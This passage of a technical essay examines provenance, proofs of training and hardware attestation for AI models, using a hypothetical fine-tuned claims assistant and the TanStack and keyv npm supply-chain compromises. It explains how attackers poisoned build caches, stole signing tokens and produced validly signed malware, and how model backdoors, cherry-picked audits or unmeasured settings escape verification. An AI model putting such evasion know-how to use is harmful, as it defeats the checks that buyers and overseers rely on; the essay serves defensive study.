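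That burden could be heavy. If the insurer required all six training claims, its gate would quarantine every quantized copy that Liu and Tsai examined, because none has an environment record.

### The record of one fine-tuning job

Suppose Alder fine-tunes a base model on conversations between policyholders and claims staff. On the second day the model's error suddenly rises. An engineer stops the job, halves the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights), removes a damaged file of conversations, and resumes from a checkpoint, a saved state of the run. When training ends, the service signs this record, shown here with SLSA's field names and shortened digests:

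```
subject                claims-assistant/weights   sha256  9c41e0...d27b
buildType              Alder fine-tuning job, version 2
externalParameters     repository      alder/claims-assistant
                       branch          main
                       passes          3
                       learning rate   0.0002
internalParameters     8 GPUs, driver version 580
resolvedDependencies   commit                     5be20f...
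                       base model       sha256    71aa3c...08fe
                       dataset          sha256    e6025d...b914
                       container image  sha256    d83b17...4c60
builder.id             Alder Models training service
invocationId           run-4417
startedOn              2026-03-02, 08:10 UTC
finishedOn             2026-03-05, 17:42 UTC
byproducts             training log     sha256    0fa9d2...77e1
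```

When the insurer investigates the bad medical advice, its staff can use this record to see which base model and dataset Alder declared. If someone later discovers a backdoor in the base model with digest 71aa3c...08fe, the staff will know that their assistant descends from it. If the recorded times are right, they can rule out a dataset created in April. They can also ask Alder for the log of run 4417 and check that it is the original.

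The record does not show whether any conversation in the dataset contained the bad advice, or whether anyone at Alder reviewed the data. Staff need the dataset itself to find out, and even then it may be hard to tell whether the advice came from the fine-tuning or the base model.

The record is also misleading about the run. It gives a learning rate of 0.0002, though later training used 0.0001, and it lists a dataset file that the engineer had partly removed by then. Neither change is recorded, except perhaps in the log. A platform that lets someone influence a build remotely must capture every such interaction as an external parameter under the Level 3 rules, so Alder's service doesn't qualify for Level 3.

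Alder could fix this by treating the two stretches of training as separate builds. The first record would have the checkpoint as its subject. The second would list the checkpoint as a dependency, along with the new learning rate and the reduced dataset. The checkpoint has to contain the weights and the optimizer state that common training algorithms keep. This state typically includes running averages of past updates, and nobody can faithfully resume or replay the run without it.

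### Why a second training run is a poor check

For ordinary software, someone else can test a provenance record without trusting the platform by building the same source and comparing the digests. SLSA accepts a reproducible build after the fact as one way to generate Level 2 provenance. An early SLSA draft had a fourth level that called for builds to be cut off from the network and, where possible, reproducible, but version 1.0 deferred it.

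Repeating a training run costs about as much as the original, and a large run can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Even someone willing to pay would probably get a different digest. One reason is rounding. Take a computer that keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4:

```
(1000 + 4) + 4  =  1000 + 4  =  1000      (1004 rounds to 1000 each time)
1000 + (4 + 4)  =  1000 + 8  =  1010      (1008 rounds to 1010)
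```

GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem. They split long sums among many processors, and the order in which they combine the partial results varies between GPU models and software versions. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the resulting small discrepancies can accumulate over a run until the final weights differ, so a correct repetition may not match bit for bit. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a 2.9% difference in accuracy between repetitions of the same training run on different platforms.

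Random choices also make training runs differ. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that two runs starting from different random weights produce different, equally valid models. A producer can remove this source of variation by recording the seeds, the numbers from which the software generates its random choices. *SciCheck* treats a few training steps as reproducible, up to small rounding differences, if the starting state and sequence of data are recorded.

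Interruptions make a replay even harder. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026), a small study of how network weights change, used the seed and the epoch number (the current pass through the data) to regenerate the data order after an interruption. A final check confirmed that each run had epochs 1 to 100 with no duplicates. The study does not claim an uninterrupted session or an independent replay of every run. Alder's run would be harder to replay, because a seed does not determine when an engineer will halve the learning rate.

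Engineers can force GPUs to compute in a fixed order or log how each result was rounded, but either method takes extra computation. Otherwise, anyone who repeats a training run has to accept results that are close to the original but not identical, and a dishonest trainer can try to hide changes within that tolerance.

### Proofs of training

Several research groups have tried to check training without repeating all of it. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers fine-tuning that a company pays a provider to do. The provider saves its state at intervals and commits to the saved states before anyone chooses which intervals to audit. A committee then reruns randomly selected intervals and compares gradients, the values that determine how each step changes the weights. It accepts differences up to a limit set from honest reruns on various GPUs.

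In tests, no attack succeeded, and the method wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals. It added 14.3% to the computation, while a replay that reproduced every bit added nearly five times as much. The provider saved its state only once every 2,000 steps. However, the method catches only deviations that are large enough in the gradients, and it does not cover attacks on the optimizer state. It also requires a majority of the committee to be honest, and it does not keep training data private during a dispute, which would be a problem for Alder's customer conversations.

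Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, make the trainer produce the evidence. Their software records a short fingerprint of the weights, the optimizer state and the data at every update, links the records into a signed chain, and replays about 1% of the updates. If a trainer falsifies k updates and each has an independent 1% chance of a replay that exposes it, the probability that all of them escape is

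```
0.99^k       k = 1:  99%       k = 100:  37%       k = 500:  0.7%
```

The method therefore works well against sustained cheating but poorly against a single false update, though the fingerprints make it hard to alter the weights between recorded updates. With this method, training a 2-billion-parameter model took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier can also ask whether a particular piece of text was in the training data.

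This overhead seems low enough for routine use. But the program that signs the chain runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour or extract its code. They disguise the code to make this difficult. SLSA's Level 3 is stricter because it requires signing secrets to be kept out of the environment where the tenant's code runs.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this assumption. The trainer expresses the computation as equations over whole numbers and proves that it knows values satisfying them, without revealing those values. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the base model unchanged. Their proof covers the full calculation of each update and keeps the weights and data private.

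*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a review that shares an author with *zkLoRA*, gives proving times of 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a job of 3,000 steps would take about ten minutes to run and four to nine days to prove. The review lists 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), on two to four GPUs, but warns that figures from different papers are not directly comparable. The Verifiable Fine-Tuning system publishes a proof with digests of the starting and final weights and a commitment to the dataset, so it comes fairly close to a provenance record that a buyer can check mathematically.

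Even a valid proof of every step would not reveal poisoned data, just as Alder's signature did not. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured also convert the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic first, so their proofs don't directly cover an ordinary floating-point run. The trainer also has to disclose its method. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the public proof or verification algorithm essentially contains the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

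*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by proving much less. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the committed model does on them. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, counting only the operations that the prototype covers. The insurer could use such a test to check Alder's model on medicine questions that Alder hadn't seen when it committed to the weights. The insurer would learn how the model scored, but not what data or method Alder used to train it.

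## Valid provenance from a compromised build

Most buyers cannot check a provenance record by repeating the build, so they depend on what the build platform recorded. On 11 May 2026, an attacker took over two release runs for TanStack, a set of open-source JavaScript libraries for web applications, and published malware whose provenance passed the same checks as that of genuine TanStack releases. The packages were ordinary software, but the malware soon spread to packages from AI companies. A service that trains models could fail in the same way.

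### How malware came out of a genuine release run

TanStack builds its libraries on GitHub Actions and distributes them through npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Its release workflow uploads to npm with a short-lived identity token, like the ones Fulcio accepts, so it doesn't need a stored password. The registry checks that the token belongs to that workflow on the main branch of TanStack's repository.

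TanStack (2026) published a postmortem by Tanner Linsley on the day of the attack. According to the copy in traeai's *Postmortem*, the attacker combined three known weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone.

The first was in a workflow that measured how a proposed change would affect the size of TanStack's packages. The attacker made a fork (a personal copy of the repository, which anyone can create) and opened a pull request, a proposal to merge changes from the fork. TanStack's ordinary tests required a maintainer's approval before running this outsider's code, and nobody gave it. The size check required no approval and built the code immediately, with the same trust as code from TanStack's own repository. GitHub (2026) calls this pattern a "pwn request" and blames it for several supply-chain incidents.

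The second weakness was a shared cache, a store of downloaded packages that saves workflows from fetching them every time. Whoever wrote the size check had tried to give it read-only permissions, but those didn't cover the cache, which the release workflow also used. The attacker's code put altered files there, though nobody at TanStack had merged any of that code. Two minutes after GitHub saved the cache, the attacker emptied the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch.

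Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache, and the attacker's program ran as part of the build. The program then exploited the third weakness, which was that code inside the build could reach the identity token. It copied the token from the memory of the process running the job and used it to upload packages to npm. A second merge a minute later started another run, with the same result. The postmortem gives these times, in UTC:

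```
19:15:44   first release run starts
19:16:22   second release run starts
19:20:39   npm receives the first malicious versions
19:20:47   first run ends, status "failure"
19:26:14   npm receives a second version of each package
19:26:20   second run ends, status "failure"
```

The release workflow's own publishing step never ran because the attacker's changes had made the tests fail. Instead, the malware itself uploaded 84 malicious versions to npm, two for each of 42 packages. TanStack's advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), confirms that the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow.

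Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran a program that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm. The program was a worm that found other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. The worm had many chances to spread, since one of the 42 packages gets over 12.7 million downloads a week, according to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026).

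By the next day, *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) listed packages from the model developer Mistral AI and from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking model outputs. NewMaxx counts 169 or more packages and 373 malicious versions, but warns that the count depends on who is tracking. The Mistral packages are libraries that programs use to call the company's models, and they contain no weights. The danger to weights is indirect. If an engineer at Alder had installed one of these libraries on a work machine, the thief might have obtained credentials for starting training jobs or signing models.

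### The dispute over the SLSA level

The attestations on the malicious packages correctly identified the builder as a GitHub-hosted machine, the repository as TanStack's, and the workflow as the release workflow on the main branch.

Kurmi (2026) of StepSecurity, which reported the attack to the maintainers, wrote that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". He called the attack the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. Several other reports repeated the Level 3 claim. If the claim was correct, the attacker got past the strictest build level SLSA currently defines.

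SLSA disputes this in a post about the attack. It agrees that the signatures were valid and that nobody could tell the attestations from genuine ones. But it puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2, which doesn't require the platform to isolate builds from one another. Level 3 does, and its rules forbid a build from putting false entries in another build's cache. The TanStack attack did this, and it also reached the signing identity from inside the build. SLSA argues that a platform that met the Level 3 rules would have blocked the poisoned cache and so prevented the attack.

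SLSA has the better case about the level. The project has an obvious interest in defending its own specification, but its argument rests on the shared cache and the exposed token, both of which TanStack reported. The attestations couldn't have settled the matter, because the level comes from the verifier's own table of builders. "Valid Level 3 attestation" therefore combines a fact about a signature with the verifier's judgment of the build platform.

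Kurmi was still right that a check for valid provenance would have accepted the packages, which was what most affected users that evening. The level is easy to get wrong because projects can reach Level 3 on GitHub, but only if their developers call a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing their own. A verifier that lists GitHub Actions as Level 3 would therefore be wrong about many of the projects that build there. According to SLSA, the shared workflow also moves trust from each project's developers to whoever controls that workflow.

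SLSA recommends choosing a builder that isolates caches at the platform level and prevents the build from accessing the signing identity. The insurer could ask Alder whether its training service does both. If experimental and release jobs at Alder share a cache of Python packages, someone with permission to run only experiments could alter the software that trains the insurer's model. Alder's provenance record would still contain the right commit, base model and dataset.

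### Which premises failed

The clearest failure was in control of the signing identity. It belonged to TanStack's release workflow, but the attacker's program was using it when the packages were signed and uploaded. Sigstore's short-lived credentials gave no protection because the program stole the token and used it during the same run. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious upload.

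Binding held. Users installed exactly the bytes that the attestations covered.

Whether the attestations were true is harder to judge. SLSA calls them accurate, and the repository, workflow and branch they named were correct. But a SLSA record also amounts to a claim that the build it describes made the artifact, and here it didn't, in the sense most readers would have in mind. TanStack's release workflow, run on TanStack's source, doesn't produce a package containing 2.3 megabytes of disguised malware, so anyone who read the record as "TanStack's release process made this from TanStack's code" believed something false.

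The record was also a poor guide to the build's inputs. The malicious input was the poisoned cache, and SLSA doesn't require a platform to list every file that a build fetches. An investigator who followed the record to the source would have found a harmless commit that merged someone's unrelated fix.

Whether the provenance was sufficient depends on what each user required. A company that required Level 3, and whose table listed npm's provenance at Level 2, would have rejected the malicious packages. It would also have rejected every genuine TanStack release with the same provenance, which is probably why few companies would adopt such a rule for all their software.

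The provenance records were out of date within hours, once TanStack knew what it had released. At around 21:00 Linsley began marking the 84 versions as deprecated. TanStack could delete almost none of them itself, because npm doesn't let a project withdraw a version that other packages depend on. It had to ask npm's security team to remove the files, and until they did, people could still install malware with a valid signature.

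### keyv: malicious source in the real release process

On 4 August 2026, another attacker took over the account of the maintainer of keyv and cacheable, caching libraries that many other packages depend on. Datadog Security Labs found malicious commits in keyv's own GitHub repository, starting at 09:02 UTC, so this attacker did not need to insert anything through a cache. The first commit added the malware, a hook to run it whenever someone installs the package, and changes to the release configuration. The first malicious release followed at 09:35, according to the security company Socket, as cited by SANS Internet Storm Center (2026).

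There is less public evidence about keyv's provenance than about TanStack's. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026), which has "Trusted Provenance" in its title, describes a compromised release path and identifies 11 malicious releases. The CyberSec Guru, a weaker source, reports that the attacker used the project's normal publishing workflows. If that is right, keyv's provenance was true in a fuller sense than TanStack's, because the release process built the package from the commit in the project's repository, and that commit contained the malware.

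Estimates of how many packages were poisoned vary widely. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* reports that one security company, SafeDep, had verified 353 poisoned versions of 79 packages, while another, Aikido, counted at least 1,381 versions of 868 packages. At the time, nobody could reproduce Aikido's total from a complete public list. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) also puts the number of versions above 1,300.

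Control failed earlier in the process at keyv than at TanStack. The TanStack attacker captured the identity of a running workflow, but the maintainers kept control of the source. At keyv, the attacker could change the source itself, and the release workflow then ran as intended.

Better isolation would therefore have stopped the first attack but not the second. SLSA describes Level 3 as a guarantee that the platform faithfully turned source into a package. A Level 3 platform would still have packaged keyv's malware, even with a fresh build environment and a protected signing key.

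Provenance is more useful to an investigator in a case like keyv's, because a record that includes the commit points directly to the malicious change. Staff should still keep their own copy of the source, because at least one of the malicious commits that Datadog found has since been deleted from GitHub.

### Closing the route into the build

Since June 2026, the GitHub component that fetches source code for a workflow has blocked the most common forms of pwn request by default. Projects can opt out after reviewing the risk. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack removed the dangerous trigger, turned off its caches and pinned each outside workflow component to an exact version. These changes close the route this attacker used. A provenance record doesn't show them, so an outsider has to read a project's workflow files to check for them.

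Linsley's postmortem also points out that once a project has registered its release workflow with npm, any code that runs in that workflow can obtain a publishing token, and nobody reviews the individual release. npm has since introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor (VPNCentral, *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*). If TanStack had required this, the malicious versions might have been held in the queue, where maintainers would probably have noticed 84 unexpected releases. Staged publishing would have protected keyv less if the thief had also obtained the maintainer's second factor.

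### Evidence of source review

Build provenance starts from a particular commit and contains little about how that commit was made. The SLSA Source Track, part of version 1.2 of the specification, covers this earlier stage. A source attestation records whether the project's branch protection was active, whether the change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. A relying party can require a source attestation alongside the build provenance.

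If the policy had required a second person's review, the thief in the keyv attack would have had to deceive or compromise that person too. SLSA also lists continuity among its source requirements, so a thief who briefly switched off the protections to push a commit should leave a gap that a verifier can detect.

The rule would not have prevented the TanStack compromise, where the release started from legitimate commits. It also depends on the quality of the reviews. The xz attacker was a trusted maintainer, and a reviewer can approve a malicious change that looks harmless. Many small projects have only one active maintainer, so a buyer who insisted on two-person review would have to do without those projects or find someone to review their code.

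For a model, the source attestation would cover Alder's training scripts and configuration, which a reviewer can read. Reading the conversations in the dataset is a much larger job, and evidence that two engineers approved the dataset's digest wouldn't show that either had examined the data.

### Expected builders and failed runs

An expected-builder rule accepts a package only if the attestation identifies the builder, repository and workflow the relying party expects. The rule rejects a package uploaded from a laptop with a stolen npm password, because the thief can't easily obtain an attestation for the right workflow, but it would have accepted all 84 TanStack versions.

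The rule might have worked better against the packages the worm infected later. Security Boulevard (2026) reports that the worm also generated attestations for packages it republished, including Mistral's, and that these appeared valid. Whether the rule would catch them depends on which identity the worm used to sign. A certificate for another project's workflow would fail a check for Mistral's release workflow but pass a check that accepted any valid provenance.

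Both TanStack runs that published malware ended with the status "failure", which was a better clue because a project doesn't normally release packages from a run whose tests have failed. SLSA says that standard verification tools don't check a run's status, but that an alert on releases from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. To check this, a verifier needs the run's identifier, which SLSA makes optional, and then has to ask the platform how the run ended.

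A program that checks a run's outcome before installing a package also has to wait for the run to end. The first malicious versions reached npm eight seconds before the first run ended, and the second set appeared six seconds before the second run did. A program that installed either set immediately would have found the run still in progress. The simplest remedy is to refuse new releases until their runs have finished successfully, though this delays every update slightly.

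According to the postmortem, it was luck that the tests failed. The attacker had chosen a payload that broke them, and a more careful attacker could have kept publishing undetected for hours longer. The run-status check therefore catches careless attacks inside a genuine workflow, but not a malicious commit that passes the project's tests. An attacker who controls the repository, as at keyv, can also edit the tests.

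For training jobs, the check takes little effort and is probably worth doing. A run that crashed on the last day may still have left a usable weights file on disk, and someone in a hurry might release it. The invented record for Alder's run 4417 contains a finishing time but no status, so the insurer would have to ask whether the run succeeded.

### Independent rebuilders

A rebuilder is a separate party that takes a project's source, builds it on its own isolated machines and publishes the result in its own repository. It doesn't share the project's cache, so the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack would not have affected its builds. A company that took its packages from the rebuilder would have got clean ones, because the source on TanStack's main branch was clean.

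Comparing the original package with a rebuilder's copy can also expose tampering, most reliably where the build is reproducible. In the TanStack case, even a crude comparison would have worked, because the malicious packages had a large extra file and an extra dependency that a build from the source would not have had.

Rebuilding checks only whether a package matches its source. For keyv, the rebuilder would have downloaded the malicious commit, built it correctly and produced the same malware. The agreement between the two packages might even have reassured people, since it would have confirmed that the published package matched its source.

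Users also have to trust the rebuilder, which becomes an attractive target for attackers if many companies depend on it. Rebuilding is mostly impractical for model weights but more realistic for the software around a model. For example, an outside party could rebuild the container image for Alder's training service to test whether somebody had tampered with the training software, but this would not show whether somebody had tampered with the training run itself.

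### Verification summaries

An application may depend on hundreds of packages, and few companies can collect and evaluate the build provenance, source attestations and scan results for all of them. A verification summary attestation (VSA) lets them delegate this work to a verifier, which examines the evidence, decides whether an artifact meets its policy, and signs a single statement of the result. Users then check the signature on that statement.

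A VSA is evidence that an artifact met a named verifier's policy, so it is only as reliable as that policy. Suppose a security company had issued VSAs for npm packages in May, and its policy required only a valid signature from the expected builder, repository and workflow. The company would have approved the malicious TanStack versions because their provenance was valid, and its customers would have received valid VSAs for them. It would have rejected those versions if the policy had also required a successful workflow run.

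The insurer would therefore need to know what the verifier checks, including which level it assigns to each builder and why. It would also need to know how the verifier responds to problems reported after it signs a VSA. A VSA signed at 19:25 on 11 May would still have verified after the researcher's report at 19:50, unless the verifier could withdraw it and customers could learn of the withdrawal.

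Delegation can still be sensible, because a specialist verifier may well write a better policy than the insurer would and can notice patterns across many customers, such as dozens of new versions from one project within six minutes. But the insurer now relies on the verifier's judgement and its control of its own signing identity, instead of on hundreds of projects and their build platforms. Anyone who stole that identity could approve packages from every project the verifier covers.

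## Hardware attestation: evidence about the runtime itself

A build platform's provenance record describes a job, but the buyer has to trust the machine that ran it. In the TanStack compromise, an attacker's program ran inside the build even though the machine was genuine and the record was valid. Remote attestation provides some evidence about the machine. The machine's hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks the statement before relying on it.

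Artifact signing and remote attestation both produce signatures, but Alder's signature on its weights is a claim about a file, wherever the file goes, while an attestation report describes one machine at about one moment. The insurer needs both, because Alder's signature can't show that the server loaded the file, and the report can contain a digest of the loaded weights but can't show who made them. The insurer can connect the two by checking that the digest in the report matches the digest of the file Alder signed.

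### From measurement to decision

Most of the systems below use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region designed to stop the host's operator from reading or altering what is inside. Intel SGX protects a single program, while Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, names the parties to remote attestation in RFC 9334, and *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) uses the same names. The attester is the machine under examination. The verifier appraises the machine's evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to deal with the machine. An endorser, usually the chip maker, issues certificates for the hardware's keys. A reference value provider, usually the software's developer, supplies the measurements the verifier should expect. If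 the insurer rents a server for Alder's model, the server is the attester and the insurer is the relying party. The verifier could be a program at the insurer or an outside service.

A typical check goes like this:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the code and settings in its initial memory. The resulting digest is the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before.
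3. The hardware signs the measurement and the nonce with a key that chains to the chip maker's certificates.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the reference values.
5. The relying party applies its policy. It might refuse a server version with a known flaw, even though the report is genuine.

The signed report has roughly this form:

```
report = Sign( hardware key,  measurement || nonce || extra data )
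```

Without the nonce, an operator could change the software and then send a report made before the change. The extra data is a small field that the software inside the TEE fills in. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this field for the TEE's encryption key for the connection. Without that key in the report, a dishonest operator could forward a genuine report from one machine while reading the customer's messages on another.

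The launch measurement covers only what was in memory at the start. For files that a confidential VM opens later, Linux can keep a log of their digests and add each one to a protected register:

```
new register value = hash( old register value || digest of the next file )
```

Software can add to the register but cannot set it back to an earlier value. The verifier recomputes the chain from the log and compares the result with the signed register value, which exposes any missing or altered entry. The relying party can then apply rules to individual files, such as banning one version of a library.

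### Attesting the build machine

SLSA's Build Levels assume that the platform's machines are in their intended state. SLSA has drafted a separate Build Environment track to provide evidence of that state. The track begins with the build image, the template from which the platform starts a fresh virtual machine or container for each job.

| Level | Evidence | What it protects against | What it leaves unprotected |
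|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | nothing | everything |
| L1 | signed provenance for the build image, which the platform checks before use | changes to the image during distribution | the build platform and the cloud provider beneath it |
| L2 | the host's software measures the start-up of the build environment | stolen administrator credentials at the build platform | the cloud provider, which supplies the measuring software |
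| L3 | hardware also measures the host's software, in practice with a confidential VM | stolen administrator credentials or malicious software at the cloud provider | physical and side-channel attacks, and flaws in the image's own software |

A side-channel attack infers secrets from traces such as timing. L2 protection also depends on the image's producer removing the maintenance programs that cloud providers use for remote access.

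At L2 and L3, the build agent, a small program in the build environment, signs a statement that ties the start-up measurements to the identifier of one build. An investigator can then connect an artifact's provenance record to the state of the machine that made it, if the record includes that optional identifier.

All of these levels rely on the software in the image, and anything the build installs later, being trustworthy. In the TanStack attack, the poisoned cache arrived after a normal start-up, so the measurements would have matched their reference values. L2 might still have helped indirectly, because it requires the isolation of Build Level 3.

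The draft is unclear about how long L3 protection lasts. It describes L3 as evidence of integrity for the environment's whole lifetime, but the listed requirements call for measurements before the build starts, and a note suggests a possible L4 for integrity checks during the build. Most likely, the TEE keeps the host out for the whole job but the measurement describes only the environment at the start, and verifiers should not rely on L3 for more than this.

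The track also doesn't fit large training runs yet. It requires a hosted build platform, so a company that trains directly on its own physical machines cannot use it. Its section on builds that span several machines contains only the word "TODO". If Alder trained on 200 servers, it would need evidence from each one and a way to show that no other machine contributed to the weights.

### Attesting a model's answer

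For inference, hardware can sign a statement about a single answer. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a system for parties who want a model to work on their documents without showing them to one another. Three of its signed statements form a chain:

```
weights statement    = Sign( hash(weights), nonce )
input statement      = Sign( hash(input), nonce )
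inference statement  = Sign( hash(system prompt, input statement,
                                  weights statement, output), nonce )
```

The system prompt is the standing instruction the model receives before a user's message. The last statement amounts to the claim that these weights, given this prompt and this input, produced this output. If anyone later changes the weights, prompt, input or output, the hashes no longer match. If the insurer had had such a statement for the answer about the prescribed medicine, it could have checked which weights produced that answer without relying on its server logs.

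Duddu and He tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on a server with Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Hashing the weights once at start-up took about a minute. After that, hashing and hardware signatures added 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time. In a faster variant, one hardware signature certifies a signing key inside the TEE, and the software signs all later statements with that key. This added at most 0.014%.

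These percentages are low partly because the system does other slow work. Generating an answer took only 1.9 to 3.2 seconds, but a second model took 8.6 seconds to check it for leaked secrets, and rewriting a flagged answer took another 29.4 seconds. In one of the three test applications, however, attestation took about 6 to 11 milliseconds per party, which would be small even compared with two seconds of answer generation alone. The percentages also leave out the overhead of the TEE, because the baseline model already runs in one. Duddu and He cite benchmarks that put that overhead below 7%.

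The hardware measures the program at launch, but the program itself later hashes the weights and submits the digest for signing. A program could be written to submit the digest of Alder's model while running a different one, so the verifier can rely on the weights digest only if it trusts the program whose measurement it has checked.

An honest program can also prevent a file swap between verification and loading by hashing the copy in protected memory. Duddu and He's software does this for each input, and a server could do the same for weights.

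Hashing a private value hides it only if the value is too unpredictable to guess. Imamura states this condition, which Duddu and He leave out when they write that hashes of private values reveal nothing about the contents. Model weights easily meet it, but a customer's message might consist of only a policy number and the name of a common drug, and anyone with its digest could hash likely messages until one matched. Adding a secret random value to each message before hashing would prevent this.

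### Certifying a property of secret weights

When Alder claims a benchmark score, the insurer has to trust whoever signed the claim. Imamura's design replaces much of that trust with trust in a public program. It would work like this for a model:

1. Alder loads its weights into an auditing program inside a TEE. Anyone can inspect the program's code, but nobody outside sees the weights.
2. The program hashes the weights and runs a test, such as a benchmark of resistance to malicious instructions. The hardware signs the weights digest, the test configuration and the result.
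3. Alder deploys the model on an open-source server in a confidential VM. The server hashes the weights it loads and adds the digest to its own attestation evidence.
4. The insurer checks both reports and compares the two digests. If they match, the running model is the one that got the score.

Liang and colleagues' mathematical proofs of test scores serve a similar purpose without depending on trusted hardware, but they require far more computation than running a test in a TEE.

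The design for weights is only a sketch so far. Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on Python code inside SGX and produces a signed report. It does not test a model or make the later comparison with a running server.

Imamura also points out that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. If Alder tried 20 benchmarks and published the best result, the certificate would be genuine but misleading. The insurer should therefore choose the test and its settings, and withhold the questions until Alder has committed to the weights.

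### A correct measurement and a broken policy

Suppose the insurer moves its assistant to a confidential VM after the spring incident. Its policy requires that the server use Alder's approved weights, that the system prompt tell the model to refer questions about medicines to a doctor, that a filter against dosage advice be set to "strict", and that the only available tool be one that looks up claims.

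The VM image contains the server program. At start-up the program loads and hashes the weights, then fetches the prompt, the filter setting and the tool list from a configuration service, so that staff can change them without building a new image. On Friday an employee tries out a friendlier prompt that lacks the line about medicines. She also sets the filter to "lenient", adds a tool that sends messages to pharmacies, and forgets to undo any of it. On Monday the verifier sees this:

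```
Item             Reported           Expected           Result
VM image         3fa107...66b2      3fa107...66b2      match
nonce            e84c19...0d5f      e84c19...0d5f      match
weights          9c41e0...d27b      9c41e0...d27b      match
system prompt    absent             -                  no check
filter setting   absent             -                  no check
tool list        absent             -                  no check
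```

The server violates three of the four requirements even though the hardware is sound, the signature is valid, and every comparison the verifier makes succeeds. The evidence is true but incomplete, because nobody set the server up to measure the settings it fetched.

The insurer could put the settings into the VM image, where any change would alter the launch measurement, but staff would have to build and approve a new image for every edit to the prompt. Alternatively, the server could hash the settings before using them and add the digests to its evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a system for public funding agencies that measures the server program, weights, scoring rubric, prompt template and security settings. The verifier compares the measurements with approved digests that the agency published in a transparency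 log when it adopted the policy.

Measuring the settings only at start-up misses later changes if staff can edit them while the server is running. Monday's report would not show edits the employee made on Tuesday. Duddu and He's inference statement is more useful because it includes the system prompt for every answer. The verifier still needs the approved prompt's digest for comparison. It also has to know which statements to expect, because their leak checker signs its verdicts separately, and an operator who switched the checker off would have no verdict to present. The insurer could likewise reject any answer that lacks a signed result from the dosage filter.

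### Disputes over the value of a measurement

Critics of attestation point out that even a complete set of measurements shows only which code is running. Like Alder's signature, those measurements would not have exposed the backdoor from the poisoned training data. Bicakci likewise points out that an agency can successfully attest a biased model or a badly designed scoring rubric. Supporters mostly accept this, but reply that knowing the code makes other evidence usable, since a safety test or code review applies to a running system only if the system runs what the reviewers examined. That seems right, but the reviewers must still do most of the work of finding flaws.

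Reference values, the measurements a verifier expects to see, are harder to justify. If a server program is open source and its build is reproducible, the verifier can build it and compute the reference value. For a closed-source program, the reference value usually comes from the developer, and the verifier learns only that a program with that digest is running.

Imamura addresses this problem with attestable builds, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. A public build program inside a TEE compiles the secret source code, and the hardware signs the digests of the source and the compiled program together. An audit of the same source can then serve as evidence about the running program without revealing its code. The verifier must be able to inspect the build and audit programs, because otherwise the verifier can't tell what those programs do.

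Xie and colleagues instead keep the trusted program small enough for users to review. Their system is a router that passes requests from AI agents to model providers. Only the part that handles message contents runs in the TEE, and it has 851 lines of code and a reproducible build. In a pilot, they planted ten violations of the program's security rules. One commercial coding agent found eight, and another found all ten. This is encouraging for small programs, but ten planted violations are weak evidence about subtle, unintentional flaws. A full inference server for a large model would also be much harder to review.

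Someone also has to maintain the list of approved measurements. Bicakci notes a conflict of interest if the agency that runs the system does this, and would prefer an independent custodian. The insurer has the same conflict if the employee who edits the prompt can also approve its new digest.

A machine's state can also change after measurement. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the server can alter its memory from inside the TEE without changing the launch measurement. The Linux file log records newly opened files but not every change in memory.

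Repeated checks can reduce this risk. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, describe a system for models on phones and similar devices, where the model runs outside the TEE. As the model generates text, the TEE repeatedly picks a few of its layers at random and checks them for a hidden watermark. If a model has 32 layers, an attacker has replaced one, and each check covers four, the chance of escaping detection is

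```
one check:    28/32       =  87.5%
20 checks:    0.875^20    =  about 7%
```

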